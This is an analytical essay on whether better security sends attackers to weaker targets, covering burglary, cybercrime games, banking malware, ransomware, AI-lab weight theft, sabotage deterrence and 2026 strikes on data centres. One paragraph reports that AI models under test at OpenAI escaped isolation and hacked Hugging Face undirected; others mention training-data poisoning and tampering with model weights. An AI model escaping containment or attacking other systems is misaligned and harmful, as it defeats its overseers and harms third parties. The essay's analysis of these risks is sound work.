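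Households respond similarly to one another. Amodio (2019) found in *Crime protection investment spillovers* that people in Buenos Aires were more likely to install an alarm or a camera if their neighbours had one. A race to be better protected than the neighbours would produce this pattern, but so would neighbours recommending a good installer.

Decreuse, Mongrain and Van Ypersele, in *Property Crime and Private Protection Allocation within Cities*, expect such races mainly in rich neighbourhoods. In their model, criminals compare houses more carefully where there is more to steal, so each owner there gains more from being better protected than the neighbours. The race drives criminals towards poorer areas, where residents are harmed by other people's spending on protection.

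A 2008 study by Sandler, Daniel Arce and Walter Enders, cited by Mathews and Lowenberg, estimated that the surge in counterterrorism spending in 2002 and 2003 brought only five to eight cents of benefit per dollar. This suggests that governments spent far too much, but not that they did so to deflect attacks onto each other. A government with no rivals could also overspend if it was frightened or misjudged the threat. To show that countries were racing to outspend each other on protection, the study would have had to find that they spent more because their neighbours' defences were sending attacks towards them.

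## Do computer attackers move on to weaker victims?

A robber who sees a guard outside one Italian bank can walk to another. A computer criminal can switch just as easily to a bank in another country, which seems to make deflection even more likely. But he may also be able to attack both banks at once, in which case protecting one does not change the risk to the other.

### The weakest target and the weakest link

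*Security investment (failures) in five economic environments* (Grossklags, Christin and Chuang, 2008) compares two games that are easy to confuse. In a weakest-link game, the least protected member determines how safe everyone is. For instance, one employee's weak password can let an intruder into a whole company's network. In a weakest-target game, the attacker harms only the least protected member. The attacker could be a criminal who needs a few computers to send spam from and doesn't care whose they are.

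In a weakest-link game, any protection above the lowest level is wasted, so everyone matches the least careful member. Even a small doubt about the others can make protection seem pointless. If each of 100 members has a 1% chance of neglecting protection, there is a 63% chance that at least one will. In a weakest-target game, by contrast, a member gains a lot from being slightly better protected than the least protected member, as the embassies did.

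Grossklags and colleagues also let members buy what they call self-insurance, such as backups of important files, which reduces the loss from an attack but not the chance of one. Backups help their owner whatever the other members do, while the value of protection depends on how much protection the others have.

Suppose that a criminal will attack the least protected of several firms and always succeeds. The attack costs the victim $10,000, unless it has paid $2,500 for backups that make the attack harmless. Full protection costs $4,000, and a firm can buy any fraction of it. As with Bachrach and colleagues' two firms, no fixed set of budgets is stable, so the firms choose at random. Sometimes a firm buys backups and no protection. Otherwise it buys some protection, goes without backups and hopes that another firm is weaker. The formulas of Grossklags and colleagues give these averages:

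| Number of firms | Chance that a firm buys backups | All firms' spending on backups | All firms' spending on protection | Expected loss | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 75% | $3,750 | $625 | $625 | $5,000 |
| 10 | 14% | $3,570 | $19,300 | $2,140 | $25,000 |
| 100 | 1.4% | $3,480 | $244,000 | $2,470 | $250,000 |

Each firm's expected cost is $2,500 however many firms there are, because it can always limit its cost to that amount by buying backups, and competition removes any chance of doing better. When there are more firms, each is less likely to be the weakest, so more of them gamble on protection. In this game, protection never stops the attack, so the $19,300 that the ten firms spend only determines which of them will suffer it.

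The group would do best to leave one firm unprotected, buy backups for it, and give the others a token amount of protection. That would cost little more than $2,500 in total. Grossklags and colleagues suggest using a decoy computer as the weak target, since otherwise the group would have to find a firm willing to be attacked.

They also consider a version in which full protection stops the attack. If full protection costs less than backups, every firm buys it, just as the embassies hired a guard for every night. But one firm with unusually expensive protection can change this result. That firm relies on backups instead, the other firms see that they now need only a token amount of protection, and the competition starts again.

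### What limits the attacker?

These predictions depend on attackers choosing one victim over another. Herley (2016), in *Security, Cyber-crime and Scale*, points out that most internet users cannot be facing an attacker who studies them and keeps trying until he gets in. If there were two million attackers and two billion users, each attacker would have a thousand users to target. Most people have poor defences but escape harm because nobody has singled them out.

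Some attackers attack everybody instead of choosing among targets. Herley calls an attack scalable if reaching twice as many people adds very little to its cost, as with spam or a virus that spreads by itself. Criminals have paid about $100 to $180 for a thousand infected computers in rich countries, or less than 20 cents each, so comparing two of them would not be worth even a minute of a criminal's time. If one owner installs better protection, the attacker loses one victim and sends the same message to everyone else as before, so the diversion effect is close to zero.

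Protection can still deter this attacker if enough people buy it. *Where Do All the Attacks Go?* (2011) argues that a large-scale attacker faces the sum of everybody's efforts, because the attack has to be profitable on average. In Pym and colleagues' model of this situation, each target spends too little on protection because it ignores its small contribution to making crime unprofitable.

A scalable attack can have a later stage that does not scale. Thieves can collect thousands of bank passwords cheaply, but banks can reverse most transfers once they discover the fraud, so the thieves need "money mules", people who accept the stolen money and send it on in a form that banks can't reverse. Herley reports that a mule is useful only once or twice before transfers start to fail. A thief with 10,000 passwords and enough mules for 50 accounts has to choose which accounts to empty. If one bank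 gets better at blocking suspicious transfers, he can use his mules on another bank's customers, so deflection is possible even though he stole passwords from customers of both banks.

Other attacks, such as a fraudulent email based on research into a particular company, take time or money for every victim. Herley's earlier paper, *The Plight of the Targeted Attacker in a World of Scale*, argues that this kind of attacker needs victims of above-average value and some way to recognise them. Hardening is most likely to deflect this kind of attacker. If he has time for only 50 companies a year and one of them hardens, he can replace it with the next on his list.

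But an attacker's difficulty in recognising good victims can reverse the effect. Suppose that only 100 of a million businesses are worth attacking. Each attack costs $4,000 and a success brings in $100,000, so he needs to succeed at least once in 25 attempts to break even. From the outside, he can pick out 1,050 businesses that look promising, of which 50 are worth attacking. Attacking them all costs $4.2 million and brings in $5 million.

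If 25 of those 50 visibly harden, he can skip them, but he still can't tell the other 25 from the 1,000 bad prospects. Attacking the remaining 1,025 would cost $4.1 million and bring in only $2.5 million, so he stops attacking this kind of business. The 25 that did nothing are safer because the others hardened. The attacker may look for an entirely different kind of victim, but he doesn't simply move on to similar firms that haven't hardened.

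Some attackers want one particular organisation. A spy who needs a certain ministry's files gains nothing by breaking into a less protected ministry elsewhere. If the ministry improves its email security, the spy may bribe an employee or attack a company that supplies its software. Bono similarly argues that governments that attack valuable infrastructure may respond to better detection of complicated attacks by using simpler ones, but don't move on to other targets.

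Hardening one target can still lead such an attacker to break into somebody else's computers. In 2020, hackers exploited software from SolarWinds, a company that supplied about 30,000 organisations, and exposed the systems of around 18,000 of them. The attack shows how much harm can spread from a supplier to its customers, and this kind of contagion weakens the usual motive for deflection. It isn't evidence that the hackers chose SolarWinds because their intended victims had good defences.

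### Banks, cards and ransoms

The best record of how computer criminals choose among banks is the instructions they give their own software. The operators of Zeus, a program that infects people's computers and steals from their online bank accounts, send each infected computer a file listing the websites to attack. In *Why Them?*, Tajalizadehkhoob, Asghari and colleagues examined about 11,000 of these files from 2009 to early 2013, which named 2,412 different website domains.

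About 15% of the domains attracted 90% of the attacks. A bank had to reach a certain size to be worth attacking, but above that threshold, its size did not predict how heavily criminals attacked it. Criminals attacked half the domains for four weeks or less, which Tajalizadehkhoob and colleagues interpret as criminals trying out new targets and dropping the disappointing ones.

The number of domains under attack at any one time also seemed to have a ceiling, which remained after the program's source code leaked in 2011, even though the leak made it easier for new criminals to start. Tajalizadehkhoob and colleagues suggest that something other than the software was scarce, such as money mules. If so, criminals who stopped attacking one bank would probably have had more mules to use against others, which is the condition for deflection.

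However, this doesn't show that banks avoided attacks by improving their security. Criminals may have dropped a bank because its security stopped them, because its customers had little money or because the criminals had no money mules in its country. An earlier study by Moore and Clayton, which Tajalizadehkhoob and colleagues discuss, has the same problem. Of 1,695 fake websites built to steal passwords, 399 imitated PayPal, while 52 banks were each imitated only once. Banks that get fake sites taken down quickly may discourage criminals, but PayPal is unlikely to have been so much less careful than all 52.

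Payment cards offer a more obvious test of whether attackers move. A chip makes a card hard to copy but does not protect it when a thief types the stolen number into a website. If chips deflect thieves, fraud should fall in shops and rise in purchases made without the card. Online sellers could then lose money because of a security measure they had no part in choosing.

Tajalizadehkhoob and colleagues report that in 2012, fraud committed without the physical card cost €299 million in the United Kingdom, €160 million in France and €35 million in the Netherlands. Britain's loss per person was about twice that of either other country. But all three had chip cards by then, so the chip alone can't explain the difference. One year's totals also can't show whether the thieves had previously copied cards or had always worked online.

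Comparing countries' overall fraud rates doesn't show whether chips shifted fraud either. By one estimate for 2006, when Britain finished introducing chips, fraud losses per $100 spent were 8.6 cents in Britain, 9.2 cents in the United States, where cards still relied on magnetic strips, and 2.2 cents in Spain. Thieves moving online might explain why Britain's rate wasn't much lower despite its chips, but so might many other differences between the countries. To show that chips caused a shift, a researcher would have to track each type of fraud before and after their introduction, and allow for the growth of online shopping.

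Ransomware locks a victim's files until the victim pays, so a criminal's income depends on how much the victim can afford and how urgently it needs the files. *A Model of Information Security and Competition* (de Cornière and Taylor, 2024) cites a newspaper report that hackers were increasingly pursuing large companies, a practice called "big game hunting". One victim was the Colonial Pipeline, which supplies almost half the oil used on the American East Coast and shut down after an attack in 2021.

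This trend doesn't fit the weakest-target game, since large companies can usually afford better protection than small ones. It fits the example of the two chemical plants, where the saboteur preferred the better-protected plant because it was worth much more to him. A later shift towards small firms would be just as hard to interpret. Large firms might have improved their protection, or automation might have made small ransoms worth collecting, and the victims' size and sector would look the same in both cases. Comparing firms that improved their protection with similar firms that didn't could separate the explanations, as Maheshri and Mastrobuoni's study of bank guards did.

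Backups are one defence against ransomware that should send few attacks elsewhere. Herley notes that ransomware works best against people without good backups. Outsiders can rarely see whether a firm has them, so backups, like Shavell's safes, can deter attackers without diverting them to other firms.

### Competing for customers

A firm may also spend on security to win customers, whether or not it expects to send hackers elsewhere. De Cornière and Taylor study two firms with similar products. Hackers observe each firm's security and number of users, and attack if the expected gain exceeds their cost. A firm with more users is therefore a more attractive target. Some users notice how secure each firm is, while others ignore the risk.

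When the firms charge for their products, they spend too little on security. One familiar reason is that customers bear part of the loss from a breach. The other is that better security makes the firms compete harder on price. If hackers are a serious threat, a careful customer hesitates to join the larger firm, so a price cut attracts fewer people and both firms can keep prices high. Better security removes that hesitation, so a firm that spends less on it gives its rival less reason to cut prices.

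Firms funded by advertising can't compete on price, so they use security to attract careful users. They spend too much on security if each user brings in enough revenue. The table uses de Cornière and Taylor's equations and assumes that a breach costs the firm and each of its users one unit, and that half the users consider security.

| How the firms make money | Share of security flaws they fix | Best share for firms and users together |
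|---|---|---|
| Charging a price | 37% | 60% |
| Advertising worth 1 unit per user | 54% | 60% |
| Advertising worth 4 units per user | 66% | 60% |

Security does not always improve when more customers pay attention to it. The firms that charge a price would fix 40% of flaws if no customers paid attention, but 33% if all of them did, because security would then have a stronger effect on price competition.

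Deflection plays no part in the overspending by advertising firms, because de Cornière and Taylor deliberately leave out hackers who switch from one firm to the other. They think the effect is negligible because hackers can choose from many firms in other markets. That is a good reason to expect little harm to the rival, but a weaker reason to ignore deflection altogether, since spreading a hundred attacks over a thousand other firms doesn't reduce the number of attacks. As with crime on Bogotá's streets, the movement would be hard to see but could still matter in total.

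Better security can even attract hackers to the firm that buys it. Arce (2026), in *Cybersecurity and Market Share in Digital Ecosystems with Network Externalities*, models services that become more useful as more people join, such as social networks. Security brings in users, and more users let a hacker do more with one successful attack. De Cornière and Taylor find a similar result when customers see two firms' products as close substitutes. One firm then spends more on security, charges less and wins most of the customers, but it also suffers more breaches than its less secure rival.

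Hackers seem to value popular products more. De Cornière and Taylor report that a flaw in the Firefox browser sold for about 20% of the price of a similar flaw in Chrome, which has more users. The prices may partly reflect how hard each flaw was to find, so they are only a rough measure of what the users are worth to an attacker.

### When attacks become cheap

AI reduces the time and skill an attacker needs for each victim, which changes how attackers choose among victims. *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (2025) predicts that launching one more attack will cost much less and that attackers will have new ways to exploit software flaws. Bono argues that work such as finding flaws and moving through a victim's network used to depend on scarce skill and now depends more on computing power.

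The criminal in the earlier example had time to attack only 50 companies a year. If he had 1,000 to choose from and one of his 50 improved its security, he would attack a fifty-first instead. If AI lets him attack all 1,000, protecting one company no longer deflects attacks onto another, but the 950 companies he used to leave alone are now attacked too.

Companies would then have less reason to overspend on protection, since being better protected than others would no longer keep the attacker away. They would still want to limit their own losses, but the greater danger would be spending too little, as in Pym and colleagues' model.

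This assumes that nothing else limits the criminal. If he can break into 1,000 companies but can negotiate only 50 ransoms, he still has to choose, and he may choose companies that look unable to recover by themselves. The Zeus case suggests that such limits matter, because the number of banks under attack did not rise when the program became easier to obtain. AI could remove some of these limits too, for example by negotiating the ransoms, but it can't as easily supply bank accounts to receive stolen money.

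Cheap attacks also make it less important to recognise good victims. In the example of the million businesses, suppose that AI cuts the cost of an attack from $4,000 to $80. The criminal now needs one success in 1,250 attempts instead of one in 25. When half of the 50 good victims harden, he keeps attacking the rest, because 1,025 attacks cost $82,000 and bring in $2.5 million. The businesses that did nothing no longer benefit from the others' protection. He still couldn't profit by attacking all one million, which would cost $80 million and bring in at most $10 million.

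Majumdar and Chavan (2026), in *Defensive Sufficiency in a Stackelberg Model of AI Security*, calculate how cheaper attacks affect a single defender. The defender and the attacker race to find a flaw in an AI system. If the attacker wins, he benefits until the defender repairs the damage. The attacker doesn't try at all if

m × μ ≥ v × r / c,

where m is the rate at which the defender finds flaws, μ is the rate at which it repairs break-ins, v is what each unit of time inside the system is worth to the attacker, r is how productive his search is, and c is what each unit of search costs him.

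If the attacker's search cost c falls by half, the defender has to double the product of m and μ to keep the attacker away. Suppose a defender has just enough protection to deter an attacker, and AI then cuts the search cost to a quarter of what it was. If the defender changes nothing, the attacker starts searching and wins the race half the time.

Discouraging the attacker completely may no longer be worth the money. Majumdar and Chavan show that, for a given speed of repair, it is worthwhile only if the cost of finding flaws faster is below a limit that falls in proportion to c. If AI reduced the defender's search costs by the same factor as c, the comparison would not change. But Bono points out that defenders also have to repair the flaws they find without disrupting their systems, while an attacker needs only one flaw that works.

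The model has only one defender, so it can't be used to predict where a discouraged attacker would go. But it suggests why AI might widen the differences between victims. An organisation that quickly uses AI to find and repair flaws may stay above the level of protection that discourages attackers, while a slow one falls below it. An attacker choosing between them would then have more reason to pick the slow one, even if it is no less protected than before.

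## Would better security at leading AI labs send thieves and saboteurs to weaker ones?

AI labs differ in how well they protect their models, so an attacker who can't get into one lab may try another, depending on what he wants. A thief who wants a model needs to copy only its weights, the numbers set in training, and may find a good model at several labs. A saboteur who wants to slow down the leading lab has only one target. A criminal who wants a ransom can choose among thousands of companies, most of them unrelated to AI.

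### A thief's second choice

Running a stolen model costs far less than training one. RAND's *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024) cites training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, and estimates that a thief could run a stolen copy for less than half a cent per thousand tokens (about 750 words). Anyone who has the weights can also remove most of a model's safeguards, as Google DeepMind's *Updating the Frontier Safety Framework* (2025) points out.

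However, several developers publish their models' weights for anyone to download for free. In July 2026, observers generally put these open models three to six months behind OpenAI's best closed ones (Perrigo, 2026, *The OpenAI Hack Is Fueling a New Fight Over Open-Source AI*). The value of stealing a model therefore depends on how much better it is than the free ones.

As with the two chemical plants, the thief compares each target's value multiplied by his chance of success. Suppose free models are six months behind the leading lab's, he values each month of lead over free models equally, and he has a 60% chance of success against a smaller lab. The table shows how far the leading lab can cut his chance of success there before he prefers the smaller lab.

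| How far the smaller lab is behind the leader | Its lead over free models | Thief's expected gain there | He leaves the leader if his chance there falls below |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 5 months | 3 months | 50% |
| 3 months | 3 months | 1.8 months | 30% |
| 5 months | 1 month | 0.6 months | 10% |
| 6 months | None | None | He never does |

Deflection is therefore most likely between labs that are almost equally advanced, which is also where it benefits society least. If the leader cuts the thief's chance of success from 51% to 49%, the thief turns to the lab one month behind, and his chance of getting a model close to the best rises from 51% to 60%. Better free models make deflection less likely. If free models were only three months behind the leader, a lab that was also three months behind would have nothing worth stealing.

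Real thieves may not value each month equally. Someone who wants help making a weapon needs a model above a certain level of ability and may not care which lab trained it. Once a second lab has such a model, he will go wherever the theft is easiest. He could also wait until a free model is good enough, so even perfect security at every lab might only delay him.

A government that wants to catch up with the leading lab would still be behind if it stole a smaller lab's model. Delaney and Acharya (2025), in *The Hidden AI Frontier*, point out that labs use their best models internally for months before releasing them. The government would have to steal these unreleased models to catch up, because by the time a model reaches the public, its developer is already working with a better one. Better security at the leading lab may therefore just make the government try harder to steal from it.

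The thieves who care least about which lab they steal from may also be the least capable. According to Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), the company's policy on severe risks from its models, people with few or moderate resources would gain most from a model's help with biological or chemical weapons, but they are unlikely to be as good at stealing weights as a major criminal group. States that could steal from a well-protected lab have more reason to want the leading lab's model in particular. Deflection is therefore less likely than one would expect from the number of labs, though a less capable thief could still manage to steal a dangerous model from a badly protected lab.

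A thief who can't get the weights might steal the lab's methods instead. Weights can take up terabytes, so a lab has some chance of noticing when someone copies them. But Thiergart (2025) points out in *Security*, a talk on protecting data centers and weights, that an important training method may fit into a few lines of code. An engineer could memorize it. Switching from weights to methods would not be deflection, because no other lab would be worse off.

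### Saboteurs and extortionists

A state that wants to slow its rival's best AI project gains little by damaging a lab that is already behind, unless that lab could take over the lead. Suppose a country has two labs, one three months behind the other. If a saboteur sets the leader back six months, the second lab overtakes it, and the country's best model arrives only three months late. To cause the full six-month delay, the saboteur also has to set the second lab back three months.

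The saboteur has to succeed against both labs. If better security keeps him out of the leading one, he no longer has a reason to attack the second, since the leader would carry on regardless. The leader's protection therefore makes the weaker lab safer. The opposite happened among the embassies, because their bomber was satisfied with any one target.

The saboteur might instead look for something that both labs depend on. Delaney and Acharya mention free software libraries that the whole industry uses, and argue that companies leave the work of fixing them to each other. If labs protect their own networks but neglect these libraries, they could push him towards an attack that harms every lab at once.

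Saboteurs can corrupt a model without destroying any equipment. Delaney and Acharya cite a 2023 study in which researchers manipulated a model's output by adding as few as 100 corrupted examples to its training data. The damage can spread if a lab uses the corrupted model to train its successors. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, expects that very sophisticated attackers might alter its models after training, either to sabotage its work or to make the models serve the attackers' ends. Anthropic's *Previous goals* describes a plan to detect such changes by checking that each output comes from the right set of weights, and the company had a working prototype by October 2026.

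Thiergart expects the temptation to sabotage to grow as rivals become more equal. She is thinking of a time when AI models do most AI research and each advance speeds up the next. A delay of weeks or even days might then decide who stays ahead, and the delayed country might never make up the lost time. A laggard would become a target once it had a real chance of winning, whether or not the leader had improved its security.

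Criminals seeking ransom have the widest choice of targets. Leading AI labs may look attractive, since investors valued OpenAI at $852 billion in March 2026, but many other companies can pay too. If a lab keeps these criminals out, their next victim is more likely to be a manufacturer or a hospital than another lab. This shift would be hard to observe, as it is when ordinary hackers move between firms.

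AI models can also be attackers. In July 2026, models that OpenAI was testing in an isolated environment escaped, reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, by exploiting an unknown flaw. Perrigo reports that no OpenAI employee directed the attack and that no one there knew of it for several days. Such a model is already inside a particular lab, so it cannot choose a weaker one instead. Stronger barriers at OpenAI would have protected Hugging Face too. As with Lojack, much of the benefit goes to others, so a lab has reason to spend too little on such barriers.

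### Google's argument for matching security

Google has argued since at least February 2025, when it published version 2.0 of its *Frontier Safety Framework*, that its security measures would reduce the risk to society only if all relevant organisations provided similar protection. It warned that its own adoption of the framework "may depend on whether such organizations across the field adopt similar protocols". Google DeepMind, the company's AI lab, called the situation a "collective-action problem" when it announced the new version.

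Version 3.1, from April 2026, keeps the claim that the measures work only if others match them, but its overview no longer includes the warning about Google's own adoption. Google also lists reasons for accepting less security than it recommends. One is that a model's protection already matches or exceeds that of similarly capable models.

This argument and the embassy model can both be right about the same labs because they concern different losses. They seem to conflict because, in the embassy model, everyone would be better off with less protection. An example with invented figures shows how both can hold.

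Suppose five labs have equally good models and a thief will try to rob whichever is easiest. His attempt has a 60% chance of success. If he succeeds, the lab would lose $1 billion in business, and misuse of the stolen model would cost everyone else $10 billion. Each lab can buy a security upgrade for $100 million that cuts the thief's chance of success there to 30%, and a second upgrade for another $300 million that cuts it to 10%.

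| Upgrades at all five labs | Labs' spending | Labs' expected loss | Expected harm to everyone else | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | $0 | $600 million | $6 billion | $6.6 billion |
| First only | $500 million | $300 million | $3 billion | $3.8 billion |
| Both | $2 billion | $100 million | $1 billion | $3.1 billion |

With no upgrades, each lab has a one in five chance of being the thief's choice and expects to lose $120 million. Any lab can avoid that loss by spending $100 million on the first upgrade, which sends the thief elsewhere, so all five buy it. Their combined costs rise from $600 million to $800 million, so they overinvest in the same sense as the embassies. But everyone else's expected harm falls by $3 billion, so society is much better off.

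No lab buys the second upgrade, because once all five have the first, each expects to lose only $60 million, far less than the second upgrade's $300 million price. Even if the other four bought it, the fifth would do better to go without. It would then be the thief's certain target and expect to lose $300 million, but buying the upgrade would cost the same amount and still leave some risk. Society would gain $700 million if all five bought it. The labs therefore spend more on security than is good for them as a group, but less than is good for everyone else.

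The example also shows why Google wants others to act. If only one lab buys the second upgrade, the thief picks one of the other four, where his chance of success is still 30%, and society gains nothing. The labs are in what Grossklags and colleagues call a weakest-target game, since only the robbed lab loses its secrets, but society is in a weakest-link game, because misuse does the same harm whichever lab the model came from.

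Google's argument is weaker when one lab is clearly ahead. If its model is three months ahead of any other, a thief cannot get those abilities elsewhere, so the leader's security protects society for three months whatever the other labs do. Delaney and Acharya suggest using such periods to prepare. For example, cybersecurity companies could use the model to find and fix flaws before attackers get an equally good model.

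Labs can also use the argument as an excuse to wait. Google's warning in version 2.0 put it in a similar position to Kunreuther and Heal's two airlines, each of which would screen bags if the other did, though both might neglect screening. The provision about matching other models has a similar weakness, because if every lab accepted whatever security its competitors had, they could all stay at the same low level. Unlike an embassy, which gained from being slightly better protected than the rest, a lab that follows this rule has no reason to improve its security once it matches its competitors.

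### How well protected are the labs?

RAND proposed five security levels, each defined by the kinds of attacker it should stop. Its researchers interviewed 32 experts and identified 38 ways of stealing model weights, from guessing passwords to bribing employees. Protection against one doesn't make up for weak protection against another, so the higher levels require several independent layers of security.

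| Level | Attackers it should usually stop | Independent layers |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs, and attacks sent to everyone | No set number |
| 2 | Professional hackers making a moderate effort | No set number |
| 3 | Major criminal groups and disloyal employees | 2 |
| 4 | Routine operations by the most capable states | 4 |
| 5 | The few operations to which those states give top priority | 8 |

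RAND judged that no lab could reach level 5 in 2024, because some of the necessary technology didn't exist. At that level, a lab would keep its weights on a network with no outside connection, except for the copies that serve customers. Some of the experts thought the level 3 measures would stop anyone, while others thought no system could seriously hinder a top-priority state operation.

In May 2025, Thiergart estimated that most leading labs were completing level 2 or moving into level 3, with a few perhaps starting on level 4 and others far below. She based this on her contacts with the companies, which do not publish such ratings in full. *Closing the AI Security Gap*, a 2026 essay, puts leading companies at roughly level 3. Both estimates are informal, so the difference between them is only weak evidence of progress.

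Google has also raised the security level it recommends for models that could help people carry out weapons attacks or serious cyberattacks, from level 2 in 2025 to "level 2+" in 2026. *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a commentary by a researcher at GovAI, explains that the new level adds protection against insiders and well-resourced criminals. Google recommends level 3 for a model that greatly speeds up AI development and level 4 for one that can fully replace a team of AI researchers.

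Labs may need level 4 soon. Anthropic considers it plausible in its *Frontier Safety Roadmap* that its systems could automate the work of top research teams as early as the beginning of 2027. It aims to improve its security broadly by July 2027. In May 2026 it doubted that isolated networks would be feasible within one to two years. By October it had built prototypes to measure how much such isolation would slow its work, and it planned to run some models in isolated environments in the near future. Those prototypes had not focused on physical security, and Anthropic says it cannot promise a specific level of effectiveness against future attackers. The *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (2026), a list of 43 security measures, aims for protection against the most capable states only by 2028 or 2029.

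Several incidents in 2026 needed much less skill than a top state operation. According to *Closing the AI Security Gap*, Anthropic revealed information about its Mythos Preview model in March by misconfiguring its website software, and later that month accidentally exposed the source code of its programming tool, Claude Code. In April, a group of unauthorised users reportedly reached Mythos Preview, which has strong hacking abilities, through access Anthropic had given a contractor. This happened on the day Anthropic began a limited release of the model.

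None of these incidents shows deflection. The first two were mistakes rather than attacks, and there is no sign that the April intruders had first tried another lab. Earlier cases don't show it either. A hacker got into OpenAI's internal messages in 2023, and in July 2025 a US government employee accidentally leaked access to at least 52 models from Elon Musk's company xAI. These are only the cases that became public. RAND's experts said that the vast majority of the attacks they knew of by the best-resourced states were never made public.

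### Do labs compete to be the best protected?

No study appears to have measured whether attacks move from one AI lab to another. A researcher would need to know when each lab improved its security and how often attackers tried to break into each one, including failed attempts. This is much harder than tracking robberies of Italian banks, because there are only a few leading AI labs and an intruder may go unnoticed for years.

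There is also little sign that labs spend more on security to send attackers to their rivals. That would work only if attackers could see which lab was better protected. Anthropic publishes its security goals but removes some details to avoid helping attackers, so much of its protection is hidden, like Shavell's safes. But Google stated that its security for Gemini 2.5 was in line with RAND's level 2, which could help a thief choose a target. A state can also learn about a lab's defences by studying its network before attacking.

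Delaney and Acharya think that competition leads labs to spend too little on security. Strict security costs money, slows research and may put off talented employees, so a careful lab risks falling behind a careless one. They add that a company may improve its security only after a serious breach, when it is too late to build good defences quickly. By contrast, an embassy that hired a guard did not give the other embassies an advantage.

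This argument is plausible, but Delaney and Acharya give no figures for what labs spend or what they would gain by spending more. A lab's failure to reach level 5 does not prove that it is spending too little, since the last improvements could cost more than they are worth. The stronger reason to expect underinvestment is that much of the harm from a stolen model would fall on people outside the lab. In the example of the five labs, that outside harm mattered far more than the wasteful competition between them.

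Labs pay attention to one another's security. Anthropic hopes that other developers will draw on its security goals and publish their own. If they did, the result might look like a race, with each lab raising its standards after the others. But as with alarms in Buenos Aires, labs could have other reasons to add protection, such as demands from customers or governments, or news of a new threat. It would be evidence of a wasteful race if a lab bought more protection mainly to look harder to rob than its rivals, even though its existing security was already adequate given what everyone stood to lose.

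### Deterrence by threatened sabotage

Better protection against sabotage could also be dangerous if it weakens deterrence between states. In 2025, Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang proposed that states deter one another by threatening to sabotage AI projects. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, describe this as a way to sustain cooperation between the United States and China, since each could sabotage or destroy the other's data centers. The threat is meant to deter a race, whereas in Shavell's model the aim is to deter attacks.

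The threat of sabotage deters a country from racing only if the sabotage is likely to succeed. Suppose winning the race would be worth 100 to a country, and successful sabotage would deny it the win and cost it another 50. If sabotage would succeed 80% of the time, a country that races can expect to lose 20, so it holds back. If better security cuts that chance to 50%, the country can expect to gain 25 by racing. Racing becomes worthwhile once the chance of successful sabotage falls below two thirds.

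If the other country expects its chance of a successful attack to fall from 80% to 50% once the new defences are ready, it has a reason to strike before then, even though its rival has not started to race. Hardening could therefore provoke an attack on the country that pays for it, and the danger would be greatest while the work is under way.

Relying on sabotage has serious problems too. *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) lists preventive war among the catastrophic risks of AI. If states believe that AI as capable as humans in every field would let its owner dominate the world, they have a reason to go to war to stop a rival from getting it. A threat meant to prevent a race could then lead to war. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum still see a possible role for carefully designed deterrence but put more weight on cooperation.

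A state also has to know when its rival has broken the bargain. Fudenberg and Koh study a similar problem in a model without sabotage, where two firms choose how fast to develop AI and both risk a disaster if the more advanced one gets too far ahead of safety measures. Restraint is harder to sustain when the firms can temporarily hide new capabilities, because one can build a lead before the other responds. Fudenberg and Koh think their results might apply to competition between the United States and China. A state that threatens sabotage faces the same problem if its rival's best models are still secret, and may also attack by mistake if it overestimates them.

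In their model, the threat of sabotage may not always be necessary. When the shared risk of disaster is high enough, racing is no longer an equilibrium, and each firm can hold back out of self-interest. At intermediate levels of risk, the firms may either race or hold back, depending on what each expects of the other. The threat would be most useful where the danger is, or seems, too low to restrain them by itself.

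Another difficulty is that each country would have to accept that its most important AI project was vulnerable. Thiergart does not discuss the proposal in her talk, but she argues that the United States cannot accept this vulnerability, because a single well-timed act of sabotage could make it lose the lead permanently. A government that agreed with her would keep improving its projects' security even if this weakened the deterrent. It might also doubt that its rival would leave its own projects exposed in return.

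Protection against theft does not necessarily prevent sabotage, however. RAND's levels cover only the theft of weights, not corrupting or disabling a model. Limiting how much data can leave a network makes it hard to copy terabytes of weights, but does not stop a missile strike or keep out a corrupted file. States could in principle protect their models from thieves while leaving their data centers open to attack. But some measures, such as isolating networks and checking employees, hinder both thieves and saboteurs, and a rival may not be able to tell from outside which of them a lab is trying to stop.

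## What have attacks on data centers shown about host countries?

In 2026, Iran, Russia and Ukraine all attacked data centers from the air. A host country can protect its data centers with interceptor missiles or concrete, or by building them inside a mountain, but an attacker may then strike a less protected country instead, just as the bomber chose the least guarded embassy. There is little sign of this so far. The attackers seem to have chosen their targets mainly for retaliation or political pressure, and most of the new defences are too recent to have diverted anyone.

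### Strikes in the Gulf, Ukraine and Russia

The United States and Israel began attacking Iran on 28 February. Before sunrise the next day, Iranian drones hit two data centers in the United Arab Emirates owned by Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud computing business. Debris from a nearby strike damaged a third AWS site in Bahrain, according to RUSI's *Iranian Data Strikes Shake Global Digital Infrastructure*. The attacks also cut power and set off fire-suppression systems, which caused water damage, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Ukraine’s Attacks on Russian Data Centers Lay Bare a Global Risk*.

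Some of the losses were permanent. In mid-September, AWS announced that it could not restart its Bahrain sites or one site in the UAE, and that it was still working on two others in the UAE, according to Geo News' *Amazon says unable to reactivate UAE, Bahrain data centres* (2026). Most customers in the UAE had already moved their operations to other parts of the world. Customers in Bahrain lost any data they had not copied elsewhere in time.

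Iran soon threatened other companies. In March, its targets included Google, Microsoft, Nvidia and Oracle as well as Amazon, according to Semafor's *Iran targets Gulf’s tech infrastructure* (2026). Around the start of April, it threatened 18 companies by name, including the Emirati AI firm G42. A day later, there were reports of a strike on a site in Bahrain that belongs to the telephone company Batelco and houses AWS equipment. MEA Tech Watch's *Iran strikes Batelco headquarters in Bahrain* describes the strike as apparently the first attack to follow from that threat.

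A third attack on Amazon in Bahrain is less certain. On 21 July, after a ceasefire had collapsed, Iran's Revolutionary Guards claimed to have destroyed the company's central data infrastructure there with cruise missiles. The broadcaster CNBC could not verify the claim (Nicol-Schwarz and Lim, 2026, *Iran says it attacked Amazon data infrastructure in Bahrain*).

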